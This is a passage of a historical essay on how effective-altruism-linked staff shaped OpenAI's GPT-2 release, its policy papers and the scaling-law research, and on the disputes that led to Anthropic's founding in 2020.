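OpenAI used the delay to study the risks with Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute and others. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. In one Cornell experiment, 72% of a group of readers found a GPT-2 news story credible, compared with 83% for a real New York Times article. In a later survey, the full model's writing scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version's scored 6.72, so withholding the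 full model offered little extra protection. Researchers at Middlebury showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their ideologies.

OpenAI also built a detector that identified the full model's text about 95% of the time, but warned that this wasn't accurate enough to use alone. Suppose 1% of a website's million posts were machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human posts. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

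By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2. A copy of the full model had been public since August with no obvious harm, so the original fear was probably exaggerated. Supporters could say that the delay had given people time to prepare, but it is better defended as practice. OpenAI expected to build models that really would be dangerous to publish, and thought it should learn how to withhold one before it had to.

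The GPT-2 decision looks a lot like the recommendations on malicious use from a year earlier. OpenAI assessed the risks before publishing, shared larger versions privately with selected partners, and watched for misuse. Brundage and Clark had helped write those recommendations, and both co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement with Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei was already inclined to secrecy. Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that he kept many of his team's code repositories and Slack channels private while pushing for reviews of information hazards, a term Bostrom coined.

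The other authors, Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and Sutskever, have no documented ties to the network. Sutskever had wanted OpenAI to become less open since 2016. Without the cohort, OpenAI would probably have stopped publishing its best models eventually, if only because they were becoming valuable. The cohort's most likely contribution was that OpenAI did so in 2019, out of concern about misuse, and published an explanation and a plan for releasing the withheld models. Salesforce, which had no such cohort, published its comparable model.

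### Why careful laboratories might stop being careful

In July 2019 Amanda Askell, Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto who advised OpenAI, published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They asked why a company might fail to be careful even if it wanted to be. Customers, courts and regulators normally punish companies for selling dangerous products, but customers may be unable to judge the dangers of AI, and laws may arrive too late. Being careful also takes time, so a careful company may lose to a faster competitor.

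A made-up example shows the problem. Two laboratories compete for a prize worth 10. If both are careful or both are hasty, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is hasty, it always wins. But a hasty winner has a 30% chance of an accident that destroys the prize. These are the average payoffs:

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
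| **A is hasty** | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 3.5, B gets 3.5 |

If B is careful, A gets 7 by being hasty and only 5 by being careful. If B is hasty, A gets 3.5 by being hasty and 0 by being careful. So A does better by being hasty whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 3.5 when they could have had 5. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and good intentions on one side won't solve it.

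Askell, Brundage and Hadfield thought that laboratories could avoid this outcome. They identified conditions that make cooperation easier, such as trust, a shared prize, and harm that falls on everyone. In the example, suppose that an accident also reduces each laboratory's payoff by 10. Being hasty against a careful rival now brings 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4, which is less than the 5 from being careful. But if both are hasty, each gets 0.5, while a careful laboratory facing a hasty one gets −3. A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do, and A should be careful if it is at least 78% sure that B will be.

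Fear of a catastrophe therefore helps only when laboratories trust each other. The paper suggested correcting exaggerated beliefs about AI races, collaborating on research, opening development to more outside scrutiny, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

Two of the three authors had documented ties to the network, and the worry about races was familiar at FHI, but the paper's analysis is ordinary economics, which Hadfield knew well. It is also hard to find anything OpenAI did because of the paper. The Microsoft deal, announced the same month as the paper, gave OpenAI more money to race. OpenAI helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2023, but by then governments were pressing AI companies to cooperate.

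### Claims that outsiders can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which Brundage led with nearly 60 authors from about 30 organisations, proposed ten ways for laboratories to earn trust by proving that they were being careful. The institutional proposals included letting outside auditors inspect a company's systems and paying people who found bias or safety problems, as software companies already paid people who found security flaws. The technical ones included keeping records of how a developer had built a system and measuring precisely how much computing power a project had used.

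The last of these could let one laboratory check whether another had kept a promise not to train a model above a certain size. But in the FHI model of AI races, teams took more risks when they knew more about each other's capabilities. A computing record could show rivals both how carefully a laboratory works, which may calm a race, and how far ahead it is, which may speed the race up.

Askell, O'Keefe, Clark, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry also contributed from OpenAI, along with researchers from FHI and Cambridge. But so did people from Google and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, and many of the proposals adapted existing practice in security and engineering. OpenAI did some of the things Brundage's team proposed, such as hiring outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release in 2023. That is hard to credit to the network, since it is standard security practice and OpenAI by then had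 millions of customers to protect.

### Policy work that came from elsewhere

Clark had his own priorities, chiefly measuring AI's progress. In testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2018, he urged the government to get better at it. He reasoned that officials who don't know what AI can do will notice a new ability only after it has caused trouble. His interest in measurement came from his years as a reporter and his work on Stanford's AI Index, and it predates any known contact between him and the network.

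Amodei also worked on measurement. In May 2018 he and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute*, which found that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. The finding was useful for informing officials, which was Clark's aim, but it was also relevant to anyone worried about the arrival of AGI.

Research on bias had even less to do with the network. Irene Solaiman led the GPT-2 report, which examined how the model wrote about gender, race and religion, and Sandhini Agarwal did the equivalent analysis for GPT-3 in 2020. Neither had any known tie to the network. For 83% of the 388 occupations tested, GPT-3 was more likely to associate the job with a man than a woman, and it used words such as "terrorism" more often in connection with Islam than with other religions. Academics had been documenting such biases in language software for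 years, while existential-risk institutes had shown little interest in the subject.

People without known earlier ties to effective altruism also restrained Altman on particular decisions. In October 2018, a week after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, news came out that Altman had joined the advisory board of Neom, a city planned by the Saudi crown prince. Clark recalls telling Altman that he couldn't stay on it. By Clark's account, Altman defended his involvement at first. He later left the board, and he doesn't remember the exchange. In 2020 Altman proposed giving the musician Kanye West early access to GPT-3, and Clark stopped that too, according to 龙. By then Clark had worked with Amodei and Brundage for years, and he left with Amodei at the end of the year, so they may have influenced his later decisions. But Clark was a policy director who had spent his career covering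 technology companies, and he probably would have objected to both ideas without any theory of existential risk.

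## Language-model scaling and the departures of 2020 and 2021

While OpenAI's policy staff were working out how to release language models carefully, Dario Amodei was helping to make the models larger. The scaling work is the hardest part of the cohort's record to judge, because larger models gave safety researchers something realistic to study but also showed other companies what to build.

### The memo on compute

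In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page internal memo called "Big Blob of Compute". Compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. According to 龙, Amodei argued that machine intelligence is essentially a function of scale, so bigger models are smarter. If so, a laboratory could build a smarter system by giving a fairly simple learning program more computers, without needing a new theory of the mind.

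龙 probably gives the memo too much credit for turning OpenAI towards large language models. Amodei made a general case for scale, but To Vima reports that Alec Radford laid the groundwork for these models. The first GPT paper, in 2018, had four authors (Radford, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Ilya Sutskever), none of whom had a documented tie to the network.

The next year, Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported in "AI and Compute" that training compute had grown 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings. They didn't show how much improvement each doubling produced.

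### What a doubling buys

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and measured each model's loss.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of 10%, the loss for that token is minus the natural logarithm of 0.1, or 2.30. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero. When a model has plenty of text to learn from, its average loss follows a power law:

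L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant, about 88 trillion. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, N_c / N is about 58,700, and raising that to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30. Doubling the parameters to 3 billion multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which lowers it to 2.19. The probability the model typically assigns to the right token rises from 10% to 11%.

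Each doubling of a model's parameters removes only about 5% of the remaining loss, so each improvement is smaller than the last. Halving the loss takes about 13 doublings, or a model about 9,000 times larger. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, nearly seven doublings more than GPT-2. The formula gives a loss of 1.60 for a model of that size, equivalent to a probability of about 20% on the right token.

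The gains were valuable because they were predictable. The trend held across six orders of magnitude in model size, and the exact shape of the network hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues found that making a model's layers fewer and much wider changed the loss by only a few percent. A laboratory could therefore train some cheap small models and extrapolate the trend to estimate how well an expensive one would perform before paying to train it.

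Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that, given ten times the compute, developers train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. The advice was partly wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a similar law in 2022 and got different coefficients, which favoured using much more text, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) recounts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model because its slope varies between kinds of experiment.

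The law also predicts only loss, not which new abilities will appear as the loss falls, and those abilities matter more for safety. GPT-3, for example, turned out to be good at few-shot learning, meaning that it could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without retraining.

### Who did the scaling work

Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that some people in Silicon Valley see Amodei as the visionary who pioneered GPT-3. The papers' contribution statements spread the credit more widely, and the one in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, is especially detailed.

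| Work | People with documented ties | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| First GPT model, 2018 | None among the authors | Radford, Narasimhan, Salimans and Sutskever wrote the paper |
| "AI and Compute", 2018 | Amodei co-wrote it | Hernandez co-wrote it |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Amodei was one of six authors of the technical paper | Radford was first author; Sutskever was last |
| Scaling laws, January 2020 | Amodei gave guidance throughout | Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led; Radford and others built the software and text collections |
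| GPT-3, May 2020 | Amodei and Daniel Ziegler helped build the models; Amodei also helped run the main training experiments | Tom Brown, Ben Mann and others built and trained the models; Kaplan and McCandlish predicted the gains; Radford had first shown few-shot learning |

The GPT-3 paper also calls Sutskever an early advocate of scaling up this kind of model. Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, had wanted a computing cluster eight times larger in the summer of 2017, at about the time Amodei wrote his memo.

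People with no known ties to effective altruism had the original idea, led the measurements and did most of the engineering. Amodei argued for the programme, ran it and did some of the work himself. Research directors often matter more than a contributions statement suggests, because they decide which projects get computing power. Still, the record doesn't support the idea that effective altruists invented large language models.

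Ziegler had come to AI through effective altruism and chosen OpenAI for its safety team. Less than two years after he arrived, he was helping to build GPT-3, the company's most capable model at the time.

### Who controlled the language project

Radford had started the language work, but the Amodeis had considerable power over it. Daniela Amodei led the project with Radford. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted to join, but Dario Amodei, then research director, strongly opposed his involvement.

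According to To Vima, Brockman appealed to Sam Altman, who lobbied Amodei on his behalf. Daniela Amodei told Brockman that he couldn't work on the project. When Altman asked whether there was any way to let him join, she offered to step down as its head. At a staff meeting, Dario Amodei listed reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified that this was being used in a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in.

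The Amodeis, who both had ties to the network, were able to keep one of OpenAI's founders off its most important project because they managed the people working on it. This is hard to reconcile with a version of the legitimacy view in which the network's members had titles but no real authority. But nobody has reported that the argument was about safety, and Radford's reluctance, if Amodei described it correctly, had nothing to do with effective altruism.

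According to The Information's profile of Amodei, as translated by 凤凰网, in 2018 he proposed a company-wide rule that any government or business wanting access to OpenAI's AGI should have to respect democracy and human rights. Other managers replied that OpenAI was in no position to judge who met that standard, and the proposal failed.

### Did the scaling work speed up a race?

People who worry about AI have two main reasons for building larger models themselves. One is that they need realistic models to experiment on. OpenAI's work on summaries used models with billions of parameters, and methods such as debate need an AI that can argue in words. A researcher who used only small models might spend years fixing problems that disappear in larger models, and miss new ones that emerge as models grow.

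The other reason follows from the scaling laws. If bigger models reliably work better, somebody will build them, and it may as well be someone who worries about their dangers. A related argument concerns "hardware overhang", a stock of computing power that nobody has yet used for training. The larger the overhang, the more abruptly AI could improve once somebody uses it, so scaling early might make progress more gradual. In *Gods and Demons*, Karen Hao describes Amodei's position as speeding up the development of AI while holding back its adoption.

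Critics reply that anyone in a race justifies taking part this way. Some who share the concern about AI argue that safety means limiting a system's power to do harm, so making the system more powerful cannot count as safety work, whatever the motive. They also point out that Amodei's group was working towards the same larger models alongside people who had made no public commitment to safety.

Hao describes both scaling laws and RLHF as safety work that helped OpenAI commercially. She also describes a feedback loop in which the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 convinced many people that AI risk was urgent, which brought money and recruits into AI safety. The movement's online forums then encouraged those recruits to work at leading laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind.

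The decision to publish looks especially awkward for Amodei, who had campaigned for information-hazard reviews but in January 2020 co-authored a paper that gave every competitor a formula for predicting the performance of larger models. Possible defences are that other laboratories could have measured the trend themselves, and that governments and safety researchers also needed to know how fast AI would improve. Still, a reliable forecast of the returns on spending was more likely than most findings to hasten a race.

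The best reply to the critics is that OpenAI would have scaled up anyway. Sutskever wanted to, Radford's models were improving, and Salesforce had already matched GPT-2 in size. This argument is fairly strong for the general direction but weaker for the timing. Kaplan and McCandlish's predictions, which Amodei backed, made it easier to decide in 2019 to spend heavily on one enormous model. GPT-3 would probably have come later without Amodei, perhaps by months rather than many years, but that is a guess.

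Knowing how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive because of the scaling work wouldn't settle whether the work was worth doing. Suppose dangerous AI was 15 years away and the work brought it a year closer. Safety researchers would then have 14 years instead of 15, so having better models to study would need to make them about 7% more productive to make up for the lost year. If dangerous AI was only five years away, they would need to be 25% more productive. Someone who expects AGI soon, as Amodei did, should therefore worry more about acceleration than someone who expects it later. But this calculation treats all years as equally useful, and the last few may be more useful because more people will be working on the problem with better tools.

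The cohort may also have accelerated AI by leaving. Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites four people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told staff to fast-track a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. OpenAI already had the underlying model, so it would probably have released a chatbot before long anyway. But without the split, Anthropic would not have existed as a competitor, and the two companies have pushed each other to move faster ever since.

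According to 龙, OpenAI employees privately accuse the Amodeis of hypocrisy for warning about AI while speeding up the race. In 龙's summary, Daniela Amodei says the founders also wonder whether they might accidentally make things worse. They had estimated that AGI would cost roughly $10 billion to build and had planned a laboratory of about 50 people, but by 2025 they had thousands of employees.

### Who left and who stayed

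In December 2020, Dario Amodei told an online meeting of OpenAI's whole staff that he and six colleagues were resigning to start a company focused on AI safety. The seven founders of Anthropic were the two Amodeis, Jack Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Chris Olah, who had written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Dario Amodei at Google. Others followed over the next few months.

If the network had been a faction that acted together, you would expect its members to have left together. They didn't.

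| Person | Documented tie before joining OpenAI | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Institutional and social | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei | Social | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell | Declared | Joined Anthropic in 2021 |
| Paul Christiano | Institutional and social | Left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center |
| Daniel Ziegler | Declared | At Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, by 2022 |
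| Miles Brundage | Institutional | Stayed at OpenAI until 2024 |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Declared and institutional | Stayed after the split; now at the Institute for Law & AI |

Three of these seven people joined Anthropic when it started or soon after. Having worked on the scaling laws paper predicts who left about as well as being one of the seven does, since four of the paper's ten authors (Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei) were among Anthropic's founders. Only two of the founders, the Amodeis, had documented ties to the network when OpenAI hired them. The other five had all worked under the siblings, according to The Information, and that shared work history describes the group better than any shared philosophy does.

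Christiano's absence is the most striking, because he had shared a house with Amodei, advised the same funder and co-written six papers with him. He instead founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI with human interests and doesn't build leading models. His choice suggests a disagreement, or at least a difference in taste, about whether safety researchers should work at the frontier.

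Brundage and O'Keefe may have stayed because they thought they could do more good at OpenAI, or because nobody recruited them. According to 龙, the exit agreement let the founders recruit OpenAI employees for a few weeks, then barred them from doing so for a year. Nobody has published a list of whom they approached. But Brundage was still at OpenAI almost four years later, long after the restriction had ended.

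The cohort included a close-knit group centred on Amodei. To Vima reports that colleagues called the group "the pandas", after he wore a panda costume to his sister's wedding. By 2020 it had private Slack channels and its own safety jargon, and a former executive told The Information that the safety team felt like a priesthood. Membership did not closely follow earlier ties to effective altruism, though some of the jargon came from the movement and an outsider could easily have taken the group for an effective altruist one. Clark and Kaplan were insiders with no known earlier tie, while Brundage and O'Keefe had ties but didn't leave with the group.

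The network regrouped around Anthropic afterwards. According to The Information, many of the company's early employees had connections to effective altruism, and its early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian technology entrepreneur. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also invested. The founders first wanted to call the company Sparrow Systems, but somebody had already registered the web address. The name came from the fable that opens Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which sparrows go looking for an owl to help them before working out how to control one.

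### Why they left

The founders' early explanations were mild. In *Anthropic AI*, a page of notes on the company, Matuschak quotes Daniela Amodei saying in 2022 that they wanted to make a "focused kind of research bet" on steerable, interpretable and reliable AI. Matuschak also quotes a press report that attributed the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. According to 龙, both sides had promised not to disparage each other, so their public statements would likely have been mild whatever the reason for the split. The accounts from 2026 are much more detailed, but many of the witnesses are partisan.

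There is good evidence that safety concerns contributed to the departures. 量子位 reports that Amodei told colleagues in a 2019 email that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary, because commercial pressure could override it. He considered moving to DeepMind. Kaplan, a physicist with no known earlier tie to the effective altruist network, suggested starting a company instead and taking the safety-minded staff with them.

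Amodei then gave Altman conditions for staying. The most important was that the safety team should be able to stop the launch of a new product. 龙 writes that Amodei expected Altman to refuse this and hoped to extract concessions. To Vima instead says that Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and refused to work with Brockman. He may well have asked for all of these things. A safety veto and reporting directly to the board would each have protected his team's decisions from Altman and given Amodei more power.

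Commercialization alone explains less of the departures. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market companies", which do good by selling products, with "public-good companies", which research AI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market, so he accepted selling AI in principle, and Anthropic was soon doing it. He objected to who decided what to sell, and how. During GPT-3's private test, for example, Altman sent him a list of approved customers, and Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned.

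Many of Amodei's complaints about Altman were of that kind. When Elon Musk left in 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told them they could remove him as chief executive. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed this to The New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi. Brockman, however, called the arrangement informal and said Altman had offered it out of altruism. Amodei eventually wrote in his notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." He had also fought Altman over whether Microsoft could block OpenAI from carrying out its assist clause.

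Someone who often spoke to Anthropic's founders at the time told The Information that opposition to Altman united them, and that they seriously believed he would cause the end of the world. Hao's account suggests a connection with effective altruism. Many executives tell people what they want to hear, but to people who think AI could wipe out humanity, the same habit in the head of an AI company looks like a threat to everyone. The network's ideas may have made a distrust that had ordinary causes seem more serious.

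But people could distrust Altman without holding those ideas. Sutskever, who had no documented tie to the network and was never close to Amodei, reached a similar conclusion by 2023. He compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages and other material on Altman's conduct for the board, and judged that such behaviour would not help anyone create a safe AGI.

According to 量子位, OpenAI's leaders found Dario Amodei increasingly domineering and suspected him of using safety to gain control of decisions. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei would end arguments by declaring something the morally right thing to do, which infuriated people outside the safety team. Seven people who had worked with him told The Information that he kept trying to gain more control over the technology they were building. In early 2020 Brockman wrote a long review accusing Daniela Amodei of inventing bureaucratic processes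 to get her way. Altman called the review "tough but fair", and she rebutted it point by point.

The most serious accusation came from Altman, who told the Amodeis he had heard that they were encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it, and so did the executive he had apparently named as his source. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior". He had some reason to be nervous, because Daniela Amodei's husband was a director, and the network's presence on the board could make an ordinary complaint look like a plot.

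Personal grievances added to the dispute. To Vima reports that Dario Amodei thought Altman underplayed his contributions, and that Amodei was angry in 2018 when he learned that Brockman and Altman planned to meet Barack Obama and had not told him. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* summarizes the Journal's story as a timeline, in which the dispute shifts towards power, responsibilities and recognition in 2018 and 2019.

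Distrust explains the conflict better than credit or safety rules do. In November 2019, Altman made Amodei a vice president who reported directly to him, and promised him the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. This should have helped a lot if credit had been the main issue, but the truce lasted a few months. Amodei also refused to work with Brockman on any terms, which is odd if the main issue had been safety rules. Neither a title nor a written rule means much if you expect the people above you to ignore it. Worries about safety made the distrust urgent, and the quarrels over status made it harder to repair.

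### Karnofsky and Christiano change places

Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director, went to work for his wife and brother-in-law's company, Anthropic, in January 2025.

Christiano instead joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026. Axios reported that he would be a director of both the nonprofit and the company, but the foundation describes him as a non-voting observer at the company. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He remains a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in evaluating models or in anything to do with OpenAI.
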